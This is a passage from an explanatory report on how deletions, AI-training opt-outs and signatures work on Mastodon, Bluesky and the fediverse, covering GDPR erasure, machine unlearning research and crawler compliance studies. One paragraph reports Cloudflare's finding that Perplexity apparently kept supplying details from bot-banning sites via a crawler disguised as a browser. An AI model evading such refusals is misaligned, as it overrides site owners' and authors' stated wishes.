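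| Copy | Tuesday | Wednesday, after the edit | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's home server | "Five" | "Six", with "five" in the edit history | No public post, perhaps a tombstone |
| Ben's server | "Five" | "Six", with "five" in the edit history | No public post, perhaps a tombstone |
| Carla's server | "Five" | "Six", with "five" in the edit history | "Six", with "five" in the edit history |
| Crawl archive | "Five" | "Five" | "Five" |
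| Training set | "Five", if the filters kept it | "Five", if the filters kept it | "Five", if the filters kept it |

A training set built from that archive, even two years later, would contain the one version that Ana knew to be wrong. It would not contain her correction or any sign that she had deleted the post, unless the builder checked the page again before using it. If a later crawl visited Carla's server, whether a day or a year after Ana thought she had removed the post everywhere, a second training set could contain "six" instead. The gap between a snapshot and the live page also matters for data poisoning, because the text that a model learns from may be gone from the page by the time someone looks for it.

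On Bluesky, the outcome depends more on how the collector handles the data. Someone recording the firehose would receive the original post on Monday, the correction on Wednesday if Ana used an app that overwrites records, and the deletion on Thursday. If the collector's program applied each change to its stored copy, it would have no copy of the post by Friday. If it saved everything it received, it would have both versions and a record that Ana had deleted the post.

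### Deletions can draw attention

That note may itself be revealing, since an author who removes one post out of thousands may have a reason to want it gone, and others can exploit that clue. Researchers use the term "deletion privacy" for a person's interest in keeping others from noticing a deletion.

Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020), in *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures*, surveyed 191 people in Europe and the United States. Eighty-two percent had deleted at least one social media post, and 51 percent agreed that a deletion indicates something sensitive, damaging or embarrassing. But the most common reason they gave for their own deletions was that the post had become irrelevant with time. A deletion is therefore weaker evidence of something to hide than many people assume, though an ordinary deletion can still make others suspicious. Fifty-four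 participants knew that someone had noticed a deletion of theirs, and nine said it had led to discomfort.

The participants worried more about companies and governments that collect data on a large scale than about friends, relatives or colleagues. Several services had already specialised in deleted material. Politwoops collected politicians' deleted tweets, and a French Twitter account republished deleted posts by public figures and ordinary users. FlowingData's *Stream of deleted Bluesky posts* (2024) describes Final Words, a similar display that monitored the firehose for deletions to show how easy and cheap access is.

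Deletion notices can reveal which posts their authors wanted removed, and the protocols handle this risk inconsistently. Under the AT Protocol, services should not distinguish between a deleted post and one that never existed, but the protocol also broadcasts the location of every deleted post to anyone listening. Nostr's relays are supposed to publish deletion requests forever, which creates a permanent public list of what each author wanted removed. On the fediverse, notifying every known server increases the chance of reaching all the copies, but it also alerts servers that never had one.

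Minaei and colleagues describe three designs that make individual deletions less conspicuous. A platform can delete everything after a set period, as Snapchat does, so that no single deletion stands out. It can hide posts at random for a while, so that an observer cannot tell whether a missing post is gone for good. Or it can delete *k* harmless posts, donated by volunteers, along with each damaging one, so that an observer who cannot tell them apart has a 1 in *k* + 1 chance of picking the damaging post. A participant in the SocialHub discussion similarly suggested that fediverse servers send decoy Delete messages. None of these designs removes copies that somebody has already made, though they may make it harder for a collector to identify the deleted posts.

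The survey also suggests which collectors are likely to hold posts that were later deleted. Participants reported that about 24 percent of their deletions came within two minutes of posting and about 35 percent after more than a week. A web crawler would rarely collect a post within two minutes, but a firehose reader nearly always would. Minaei and colleagues also cite research showing that by 2016, users had removed around 5 percent of Twitter posts more than six years old. If Bluesky users deleted posts at the same rate, a file of a million posts would eventually contain about 50,000 deleted ones.

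### Can an author withdraw a post from a finished dataset?

Removing a post from a dataset is technically simple if the dataset's owner cooperates. The owner finds the post by its address or its author's identifier, deletes it and publishes a new version of the file. The Stack, a large collection of computer code for training AI, worked this way. Programmers could ask its maintainers to exclude their code, and people who downloaded the collection agreed to switch to newer versions as they came out. The maintainers could not ensure that everyone did.

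A crawl archive is harder to change. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl had assured publishers it was removing their articles at their request, but that he still found the articles in its archives. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told him that the organisation was making an earnest effort, but that its file format did not allow deletion. Even if Common Crawl did rewrite its files, C4, FineWeb and other corpora already built from them would not change.

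Ana can also request erasure under European law, and unlike a Delete message, this request has legal force. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have an organisation erase their personal data in several situations, including when the organisation has no lawful basis for using the data, when it no longer needs them, and when the person objects to the use and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. The organisation normally has one month to respond. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants any copies erased.

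The right to erasure does not apply where the data are necessary for freedom of expression, or where erasure would make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it, provided that the researchers have suitable safeguards. An organisation that has removed names and identifiers may be able to show that it can no longer tell which posts are Ana's, in which case she has to supply information that identifies them. Her largest problem is finding out who holds a copy, because most collectors who read a public stream never tell the people who wrote the posts.

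### Can a developer remove a post from a trained model?

Deleting Ana's post from a corpus does not change a model already trained on it. An engineer cannot simply erase the post from the model, because its effect is spread over weights that the rest of the corpus also shaped. Whether the GDPR still applies depends on whether the model contains personal data, and regulators have disagreed about that. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the position that a large language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

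The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, did not accept that as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the request of the Irish regulator, requires a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of people in the training set from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A developer who claims a model is anonymous needs evidence, such as tests of how well it resists extraction.

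The GDPR continues to apply to a model that fails this test. The opinion lists measures that could help a developer justify training on public data, including a delay between collecting the data and using them, an unconditional opt-out, and a right to erasure even where Article 17 does not require one. A delay would have helped Ana if the developer had checked her page again before training. The Board also suggests letting people report personal data that a model has reproduced, so that the developer can consider ways to remove those data from the model. If a developer has trained on data unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete part of the dataset or, if necessary, the whole dataset or model. The opinion guides national regulators but does not decide any case.

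It would be easier for Ana to use these rights if she could show that a model had learned from her post. Researchers call a test for this a membership inference attack. It typically looks for texts on which the model's error is suspiciously low. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several such tests on models whose training data they knew, and most did barely better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) got better results in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. But their method involved training many comparison models, which no ordinary author could afford, and it was still not very accurate under realistic conditions.

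A model that reproduces the post word for word would be much better evidence. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated sequences that appeared ten times in their training data about a thousand times as often as sequences that appeared once. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a short post that appears only once. The risk is greater for a popular post that appears on many servers' pages, if the corpus builders don't remove the duplicates.

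The surest way to remove a text's influence is to delete it from the corpus and retrain the model from scratch, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do for one post. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the amount of retraining by splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting an item then requires retraining only the model that was trained on it. The method guarantees that the item's influence is fully removed, but developers have to adopt it before training begins, and models trained on only a fraction of the data tend to be less accurate.

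Most research on language models has looked for approximate methods that adjust a finished model. Many of them reverse the ordinary training process for the text to be forgotten. A simple form of unlearning minimises

L = L_keep − λ · L_forget

where L_forget is the model's error on the unwanted text, L_keep is its error on text it should still handle well, and λ sets the balance between them. Lowering L pushes up the error on the unwanted text. But that error has no upper limit, so a developer who goes on too long can ruin the model, while one who stops early may leave the information in place.

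Tests of such methods found both problems. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for making models with seven billion weights forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most methods made the models less likely to repeat the text, but all but one of the eight left strong traces of it. Most also often damaged the models' general abilities and worked poorly with large amounts of text or repeated requests. That is a serious weakness for social media, where people delete posts all the time.

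Unlearning methods may also suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning, and 83 percent after the researchers stored each weight in only four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they could not have learned from the retraining.

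Lee, Foote and colleagues tested a more robust method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They first suppressed the unwanted ability in a model, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate the model's answers. The copy learned to give those answers without picking up the suppressed ability. In small-scale tests on languages and arithmetic, it resisted relearning the ability about as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and the method took 60 to 80 percent as much computation as retraining. A developer might do this once to remove a dangerous ability, but not every time someone deletes a post.

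Unlearning a post would not necessarily remove its information either. If Ben quoted Ana's post in a reply, or a local newspaper repeated it, the model could have learned the same fact there. A developer can filter a chatbot's answers to stop it from repeating certain text, which is much cheaper than unlearning, but the filter doesn't change the model or affect copies that other people have downloaded. Ana's best chance is therefore to reach the developer before training starts. If the developer deletes her post from the corpus then, no unlearning is needed for that copy, and later models trained on the corrected corpus won't be trained on it either.

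## How do users and servers refuse AI training, and does anyone obey?

A consent signal is a machine-readable statement of whether others may reuse content, for example to train AI. Ana can use one to refuse before training starts, when her post is still easy to leave out. But none of the signals on Mastodon or Bluesky prevents a program from copying a public post, and most of those already in use concern search engines or unwanted bots rather than AI.

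### What a user can set

The simplest signal on Mastodon is the #nobot hashtag that some people put in their profiles. It works only if a program's author knows the custom and writes code to check for it, as Damie and Cyffers did. A web crawler gathering text for a corpus will normally ignore the tag and save it with the rest of the profile.

Mastodon also has a formal setting that asks search engines not to index a person's pages. Another, introduced in 2023 and off by default, lets people find someone's public posts through Mastodon's own search. Mastodon sends this second choice to other servers as part of the profile, so a server with copies of Ana's posts can tell whether she wants them to be searchable. Mastodon has no equivalent setting for AI training.

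Bluesky users can ask apps not to show their account to anyone who isn't logged in. Bluesky's own app and website comply, so a crawler visiting the site won't find their posts. But Bluesky warns that other apps may not honour the request and that the setting does not make the account private. The setting blocks web crawling, which captures very little of Bluesky. The posts still go out on the firehose and remain in the public repository, where nearly all of Bluesky can be collected.

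### What a server can set

A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site that each should avoid. A crawler that follows the convention reads this file first. On Mastodon, only the server's administrator can edit the file, and it applies to everyone with an account on that server. A user who objects to AI training but whose administrator doesn't care has to persuade the administrator or move to another server.

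Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found the same problem among the 203 professional artists they surveyed for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Nearly all wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but more than 60 percent had not heard of robots.txt. Most artists' websites were also on hosting services that did not let them edit the file.

In 2023, Mastodon added OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to the default robots.txt file in its software. Administrators who want to refuse other AI companies have to add each crawler themselves and keep the list up to date. In its website's early robots.txt file, Bluesky allowed every crawler and suggested that anyone planning to collect posts in bulk look at the protocol's data stream instead.

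The main weakness of robots.txt on these networks is that it covers only the pages of a website. A program that listens to the firehose, or a fediverse server that receives posts in its inbox, doesn't need to read the file.

### What happened to mastodon.social's ban

An operator can also refuse AI training in its terms of service. The organisation that develops Mastodon also runs two servers, mastodon.social and mastodon.online. In June 2025 it emailed their users a summary of new terms that would explicitly ban scraping "for unauthorized purposes, e.g. archival or large language model (LLM) training", according to Fediverse Report. Neowin's *Mastodon updates terms of service to ban AI model training on user data* reported that the terms would take effect on 1 July.

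Most of the criticism that followed was about other clauses. Users would have given Mastodon a licence to their posts that they could not revoke, even by deleting their accounts. The terms also required arbitration in place of lawsuits, which the writer Cory Doctorow strongly opposed. It was also unclear whom the terms would bind once a post had reached another server. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's chief executive, replied that the lawyers had no experience with federated platforms. In a version of his reply that the Lemmy user pulsewidth reposted, he added that the lawyers were working for free, and that nobody in the community had pointed out the issue in the year or so that the draft had been around.

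Mastodon then withdrew the terms. In a note in *Updating some legal features*, it announced that the process was on hold as of 20 June 2025 while it revised the text, and promised a new date later.

In July 2026, Kollmann's *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers* presented a complete rewrite of Mastodon's terms, which took effect on 31 August. She describes the first version as "effective July 01st, 2025", but also writes that the two servers had until then operated mainly under server rules and a code of conduct, which fits the note from June 2025. The July date was probably only the planned one, and the ban on AI training probably never took effect.

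It is also unclear whether the ban has returned. Mastodon wrote the new terms with help from Neil Brown, the lawyer who had rejected the "fair game" argument about Bluesky posts. It published a draft for comment in October 2025. Kollmann's announcement covers users' responsibilities, acceptable use, content ownership and federation, but does not mention AI or scraping. The full terms may still restrict either one, but Mastodon no longer presents a training ban as one of the terms' purposes. Mastodon planned another update to the terms for December 2026, to add service rules and information about the EU's Digital Services Act.

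Even a clear ban in a server's terms might not cover crawlers. Kollmann stresses that the terms apply strictly to users registered on the two servers, while a crawler reads public pages without registering. In a similar case, *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), an American court found that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not prohibit a company from scraping public data while logged out. The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so other terms could lead to a different result.

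### Bluesky's Proposal 0008

In March 2025 Bluesky proposed a signal that users would set themselves. Under Proposal 0008, *User Intents for Data Reuse*, each account could store one record of its preferences in its repository. Fediverse Report lists four categories:

- generative AI
- protocol bridging, which means copying posts to other networks, as Bridgy Fed does
- bulk datasets, such as the ones on Hugging Face
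- public archiving and preservation

Users could allow or deny each category or leave it undefined, and their choices would apply to every app on the AT Protocol, not just Bluesky. The default is undefined, so a person who never opened the settings would have neither agreed nor refused, and each project would decide for itself whether that permits reuse. Bluesky compared the mechanism to robots.txt. *Bluesky proposes new privacy settings for its users* (2025) quotes the company as writing that it "does carry ethical weight, but is not legally enforceable".

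BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training* reports that some users were alarmed by the proposal, which they saw as a retreat from Bluesky's promise not to train AI on their posts. The technology writer Molly White thought they had misread it, because scraping was already happening and the proposal would only let people object. But she questioned whether scrapers would comply, since the signal depends on their wanting to behave well, and some AI companies had already ignored robots.txt or used pirated material.

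Adoption has been limited. *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo* links to a working tool, first built at an IETF hackathon, that lets any AT Protocol account publish such a declaration, and to a modified test copy of the Bluesky app that passes the preference to web crawlers. But the tool stores its records under a "demo" name, and Bluesky does not appear to have added the setting to its main app. In April 2026 developers were still discussing 0008 as a proposal.

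### A more detailed proposal

One of those developers, ngerakines, argued that a single switch for generative AI was too crude. Someone might be happy for a chatbot to look up a post and cite it, but object to a company training a model on it. His proposal, published that month, splits AI use into four:

- **Training** includes fine-tuning and similar ways of changing a model.
- **Inference** means giving a post to a finished model as reference material while it answers a question.
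- **Synthetic content** covers imitations of a person's style and artificial personas based on their posts.
- **Embedding** turns a post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, usually for search. Proposal 0008 deliberately leaves this out of its AI category.

The proposal's example of a default record, dated 4 April 2026, applies to the whole account, denies training and synthetic content, and allows inference. It omits embedding, so that choice remains undefined. Each answer has its own date, so a developer can check whether a refusal came before or after the data was collected.

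Users could add exceptions in further records. In the example, a second record allows one named company to train on the account's data. It covers only training, so the user's default preferences still apply to the company's other uses. A third record denies all four uses for one type of content, Bluesky posts.

These exceptions can conflict. If the named company wants to train on the user's posts, the second record permits it and the third forbids it. The proposal leaves the result undefined for now and suggests that software apply whichever exception it finds first. A user who wanted to protect their posts from everyone could therefore lose that protection by making an exception for one company.

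In aaronstevenwhite's view, the new categories are an improvement but cannot solve the underlying problem. A person might want to let academic researchers fine-tune a model on their photos but not pretrain one. Proposal 0008 cannot express this because it does not allow conditions about purpose or about who is using the data. Someone must also decide whether each added distinction belongs on the official list, and archivists, artists and AI researchers will want different lists. The post suggests letting communities define their own categories and translating between them, with a record of what each translation loses.

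ngerakines published the proposal as a request to add a new format to a shared community collection. A settings page and sample software were still to come.

### The IETF's draft and the companies' shortcut

Anyone who collects data from many sites would find it easier to obey one vocabulary for AI preferences than a dozen. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, created a working group called AI Preferences to write such a vocabulary. The group expected to finish that year, but IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that its September call for final comments did not get the response it had anticipated. Minutes from the March 2026 meeting, published by the IETF, record that the group had removed many contentious terms but made little progress between its interim meetings.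 IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group's charter page, gives August 2026 as the target date for both of the group's documents and excludes technical enforcement from its work.

The group missed that date too. The 19 August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carries a warning that the text does not reflect consensus. It defines two uses. The first, AI model training, means changing the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, so training a spam filter would not count. The second, search, means directing people to the original with a link, and excludes summaries. The preference for each use can be allowed, disallowed or unknown, and the draft leaves open what to do when it is unknown. If two statements conflict and nothing else settles the matter, the more restrictive one applies. In ngerakines's proposal,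 by contrast, a specific permission can override a general refusal.

On 30 October 2026, without waiting for the working group, the four largest search and AI providers (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) announced support for a signal written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* reuses the robots.txt format but puts a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. An administrator can then refuse AI training by every participating company in a few lines, without keeping a list of crawlers.

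Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the document has no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, which receives over a thousand a year. But all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027, and Cooper expects it could become the standard in practice whatever the working group decides. She also notes that the signal has no matching option for search, and that the industry's attention has already moved from training to inference, which the working group is still arguing about.

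The companies will not all apply the opt-out in the same way. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and limits it to "foundational generative AI training". *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini models consult web pages to support an answer. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as refusals of AI training, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

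The shared signal would help Mastodon, because its developers could add the lines to the default file and thousands of servers would start refusing AI training as they upgraded. It would not cover Meta, which was not among the four companies and whose alleged list of scraped sites included Mastodon servers. *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, October 2026) quoted a Nieman Lab report in which legal experts warned that Meta's new business terms could override robots.txt on websites. Meta had removed the word "train" from the permitted uses and insisted that it would not misuse the terms. The terms affect only sites that accept them, which probably include few fediverse servers.

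### Why a refusal may not travel with a post

Suppose Ana's Mastodon server refuses every AI crawler. She posts in a gardening forum on a Lemmy server, and a dozen other Lemmy servers receive the post and display it on their own pages. Each server has its own robots.txt, so a crawler that obeys all of them can still collect Ana's post from any server that allows crawling. Nothing on that server indicates that Ana's own server refuses AI crawlers.

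Signals differ in how much of them reaches the holder of a copy:

| Signal | What it refuses | What happens when someone copies a post |
|---|---|---|
| #nobot | Automated programs in general | Fediverse servers copy it with the profile, but it is not part of the post |
| Mastodon's own search setting | Search of the person's posts | Fediverse servers copy it with the profile |
| Bluesky's logged-out setting | Display to people without a login | It stays in the profile record, separate from the posts |
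| robots.txt | Whatever the administrator lists | It stays behind on the original server |
| Terms of service | Whatever the operator prohibits | They may not bind the operator of another server |
| Proposal 0008 | Any of its four categories | A copy of the whole repository includes it, but a file of posts usually would not |

Another problem with robots.txt is that a preference in the file shows only that it came from the server, as Keller and Thomson note. A collector cannot tell whether Ana agrees with it, and her administrator may be refusing on behalf of thousands of people who were never asked.

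Terms of service have the same limit. W Social is a European service on the AT Protocol. Its *Terms of Use (for the Beta Phase)* (2026) warn users that anyone on the network may copy and redistribute their posts, and that other services follow their own terms. Fediverse Report doubted that people agree on how terms should work across federated servers, let alone how to put this into legal language.

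A signal stored in an AT Protocol repository has the best chance of staying connected to a post. The firehose broadcasts it, and anyone who knows the author's DID can look up the current version. But people using a dataset can only do this if it keeps the DIDs, which also identify the authors. Anonymising the dataset protects people better, but later users then can't check who has refused.

### Do crawlers and dataset makers obey?

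No published study appears to have measured compliance on Mastodon or Bluesky. In research on ordinary websites, compliance varied with who ran the crawler and what it was for.

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. Researchers at Duke University changed the robots.txt files on the institution's websites and tracked the response for 40 days, covering 130 bots that identified themselves and many that did not. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, so websites that ban them completely can expect the least compliance. Some kinds of bots, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file.

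Liu and colleagues found that most crawlers run by large AI companies for training respected robots.txt. The main exception was Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. AI assistants that fetch pages at a user's request complied less often. This suggests that a robots.txt refusal on a Mastodon server would keep away some of the biggest collectors but not all. The findings conflict with what Meta employees told Drop Site News about their company's crawlers, though Meta disputed that report.

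Firms that sell protection against bots have published more alarming results. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. In 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that banned all bots, then asked AI assistants about them. It reported that ChatGPT stopped crawling when it read the ban, while Perplexity still supplied details from the sites, apparently using a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed the findings. Both firms profit from worry about scraping, but Cloudflare's test is simple and other researchers could repeat it.

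All these studies can identify only crawlers that announce themselves or behave recognisably. Collectors who imitate ordinary visitors go uncounted, so measured compliance is probably higher than true compliance.

For dataset makers, a refusal may come after a crawler has already saved the page. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that refusals had spread quickly. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover about 5 percent of all the text in C4, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4. The dataset dates from 2019, so anyone who still trains on it uses much text whose publishers now object.

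*Apertus* (2025), a Swiss language model with openly published training data, applied refusals retroactively. It excluded text from sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the text came from crawls made years earlier. If Ana's server had added a ban in 2024, this would have removed her posts from a 2021 crawl of that server. Copies of her posts on other servers without a ban would have stayed.

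Developers may lose little by obeying opt-outs. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 1.5 billion weights trained with and without the text that websites had opted out. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero. Excluding major publishers did make models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The experiment used small models and did not test social media separately, but it weakens the argument that developers need every page they can reach.

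Among academic researchers, Damie and Cyffers obeyed such signals, while Zignani and colleagues did not ask for consent. On Bluesky, researchers who use the firehose have had no standard AI preference to obey.

### What an opt-out means in European copyright law

In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for computer analysis, known in EU law as text and data mining, if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4, rightsholders can opt their works out, and for content online they should do so by machine-readable means. A company that copies the work anyway cannot rely on this exception and needs another legal basis.

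Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. If Ana refuses all data mining, an AI company may have to leave her posts alone, but a university can still collect them for research. Data protection law still applies to both the company and the university.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including for identifying and respecting Article 4 refusals. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to following machine-readable preferences. Meta declined to sign, but Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed.

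Courts are still working out what counts as machine-readable. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled that news publishers whose robots.txt files named only certain AI crawlers had not validly refused a different company. By that reasoning, Mastodon's default robots.txt file would reserve rights against OpenAI but perhaps nobody else. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court ruled on a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that had built a dataset of images and captions. The website that hosted his photo had terms, written in plain English, that prohibited automated use. The court found no proof that software could have understood such a sentence in 2021, when LAION collected the data. The answer might be different for a dataset collected today, since language models can read terms of service easily.

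Neither court had to address how refusal works on a federated network. Only a rightsholder can reserve rights, and the rightsholder of an original post is normally Ana, not her server's administrator. A short post can qualify for copyright, since the EU's top court accepted in 2009 that eleven words might be original enough, but many everyday remarks will not. If the administrator writes the robots.txt file, a company could argue that Ana never refused. If her server refuses but another displays a copy without restriction, the company could argue that it had no way to know. A signal in Ana's own repository would answer the first argument, and it would answer the second if a court expected the company to look there.

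US copyright law has no comparable opt-out. Courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, and robots.txt has little legal force of its own. In the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal judge in New York found in December 2025 that the file was not a technical barrier protected by law and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign.

### Should reuse require permission?

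Some people think that publishing a post on an open network is enough to permit AI training on it. They argue that Ana chose a system designed to distribute copies, and she can't expect to control everyone who reads them. On this view, a program that learns from a million posts does much the same as a person who reads widely. Requiring permission for each post would also favour companies that can afford licences and lawyers over students, volunteers and small firms.

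The argument for prior consent is that allowing people to read a post doesn't mean allowing them to reuse it. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that authors should have a say in how others use their work, including the right to sell a licence for it. It also argues that innovation will continue because many authors do consent and plenty of material is available, which fits what Fan and colleagues found about general knowledge. People who post publicly may also not expect their posts to end up in a dataset. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, and most did not know that researchers used public tweets. Most also thought researchers should ask first, although their answers varied with the purpose of the study. The reaction to the Hugging Face dataset suggests that many Bluesky users feel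 the same way.

Rules aimed at AI companies can also restrict researchers and archivists. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) defends automated access as a central benefit of an open internet, because people need it to find, preserve and analyse information. Reddit has already restricted such access. In August 2025 it limited what the Internet Archive could reach on its site, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Mastodon's abandoned terms would have banned unauthorised archiving along with AI training, and this could have affected projects such as Indiana University's.

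Separate categories can reduce this conflict. Under Proposal 0008, Ana could allow public archiving and deny generative AI, and the archive could keep her refusal with her posts. EU law makes a similar distinction when it protects scientific research from opt-outs. But collectors must still decide how to treat people who express no preference, and on most services most users never change the default. If collectors treat "undefined" as permission, nearly everything stays available. Treating it as refusal may leave them with only the posts of an unusual minority, which would be a poor sample for both research and AI.

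In 2024, Bridgy Fed's developer, Ryan Barrett, first planned to copy public posts between Mastodon and Bluesky unless their authors opted out. After angry protests from Mastodon users, he changed the service so that people had to opt in.

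## What does a signed post prove about who wrote it?

A service like Bridgy Fed, which now copies posts only from people who have opted in, has to know which account each post came from. Federated networks provide evidence of this through digital signatures. Each account has a private key that creates signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, and changing a single character makes the check fail. On Bluesky, the signature covers the posts an account has stored, while on most of the fediverse it covers only the delivery of a post from one server to another.

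### How the AT Protocol ties a post to an account

Most AT Protocol accounts have a type of permanent identifier called did:plc. DID PLC's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) explains that the identifier comes from a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the account's first entry in a public registry. Each later entry refers to the previous one and needs a signature from a "rotation key" that controls the identity. The registry's operator could refuse an entry, or favour the wrong entry when two compete, but could not forge one.

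Anyone can use the identifier (DID) to look up a document that lists the account's PDS, the handle it claims and its public signing key. According to AT Protocol's *DID*, the identifier is the account's primary identity, so an account without a working handle can still post.

Ana's PDS arranges her records in a tree. The tree's nodes contain the hashes of individual records and of other nodes, so the hash at the top, called the root, depends on every record in her repository. Whenever the repository changes, her PDS signs the new root together with her DID and a revision number, as AT Protocol's *Repository* describes. Someone who has a copy of one of her posts can check it in four steps:

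1. Look up Ana's DID and get her public signing key.
2. Compute the hash of the post's record and find it in a node of the tree.
3. Compute that node's hash, find it in the node above, and repeat up to the root.
4. Check the signature on the root with the public key.

Each level of the tree has about four times as many entries as the one above, so a repository with a million records has about ten levels (log₄ 1,000,000 ≈ 10). The checker therefore needs roughly ten nodes instead of the whole repository, and does not have to contact Ana's PDS. The check works the same whether the copy came from a relay, a researcher or a stranger.

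Old copies are harder to check. Ana normally gets a new signing key when she moves to another PDS, so signatures made with her old key fail against her current one. The signed root doesn't identify the key that signed it, but the did:plc registry permanently keeps past entries and their dates, so a careful checker can usually find the right key. The other type of identifier, did:web, depends on a domain name and has no such history.

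The signature does not prove when Ana wrote the post, because her app supplies the date. Someone who recorded the firehose can say only that the post existed by the time it arrived. Valid signatures also do not prove that a collection is complete. Atproto's specification acknowledges that if a relay dropped every message from one account, services downstream would not necessarily notice.

The PDS normally holds the signing key and signs on the user's behalf. A valid signature could therefore come from Ana, from someone who had stolen her password, or from the PDS's operator. Bluesky Social PBC hosts nearly all accounts, so it could in principle sign a false post for almost anyone on the network. The protocol's records contain no evidence that it has, but a signature protects readers less against forgery by the host than against forgery by others.

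### Why most fediverse copies carry no proof

A Mastodon user's server also holds the user's private key. When Ana's server delivers a post, it computes a hash of the message and signs the hash along with the destination and the date. Ben's server then gets Ana's public key from her server and checks the signature. According to Mastodon's documentation, a signed request can be at most 12 hours old, which makes it harder to record a delivery and resend it later.

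The signature is attached to the request that delivers the post, not to the post itself. Once Ben's server has stored the text in its own database, the signature is no longer needed. *ActivityPub and HTTP Signatures* (Barrett and nightpool, 2024) calls such signatures "ephemeral" because they authenticate requests rather than long-lived data. Ben's server also cannot reuse the signature to forward the post. According to Fedify, a toolkit for building fediverse servers, each new recipient requires a new request and therefore a new signature, which Ben's server cannot make without Ana's key.

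A server that receives a forwarded post can instead fetch the original from the author's server. W3C guidance describes this as trusting that server rather than checking the author's signature. This works only while the author's server still has the post. In the earlier example, Carla's server kept Ana's post about the library after Ana deleted it. Someone who finds that copy has no original to compare it with and has to rely on Carla's server for the claim that Ana wrote it.

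Developers have tried to fix this by adding signatures to the posts themselves. Mastodon has supported one method since 2017, but its documentation calls its version outdated and advises other developers not to adopt it. Mastodon uses it mainly for posts sent through relays and for the deletion notices that a server sends when it shuts down permanently.

A newer proposal, *FEP-8b32* (silverpill, 2022), has the poster's server convert a post to a standard form, hash it, sign the hash and attach the result, called an integrity proof, to the post. Any server that forwards the post can pass the proof along. Several smaller projects, including Mitra and Hubzilla, have implemented the proposal, and Fedify attaches these proofs automatically.

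Mastodon has started to support the proposal too. In August, it announced that version 4.7 could verify integrity proofs (Mastodon, 2026). Version 5.0, released on 2 December (Mastodon, 2026), also forwards messages that contain them, according to developer notes published a week earlier (Mastodon, 2026). None of these announcements mentions adding proofs to posts written on Mastodon itself. Mastodon has more than 60 percent of all fediverse accounts, so most fediverse posts probably still lack a lasting signature.

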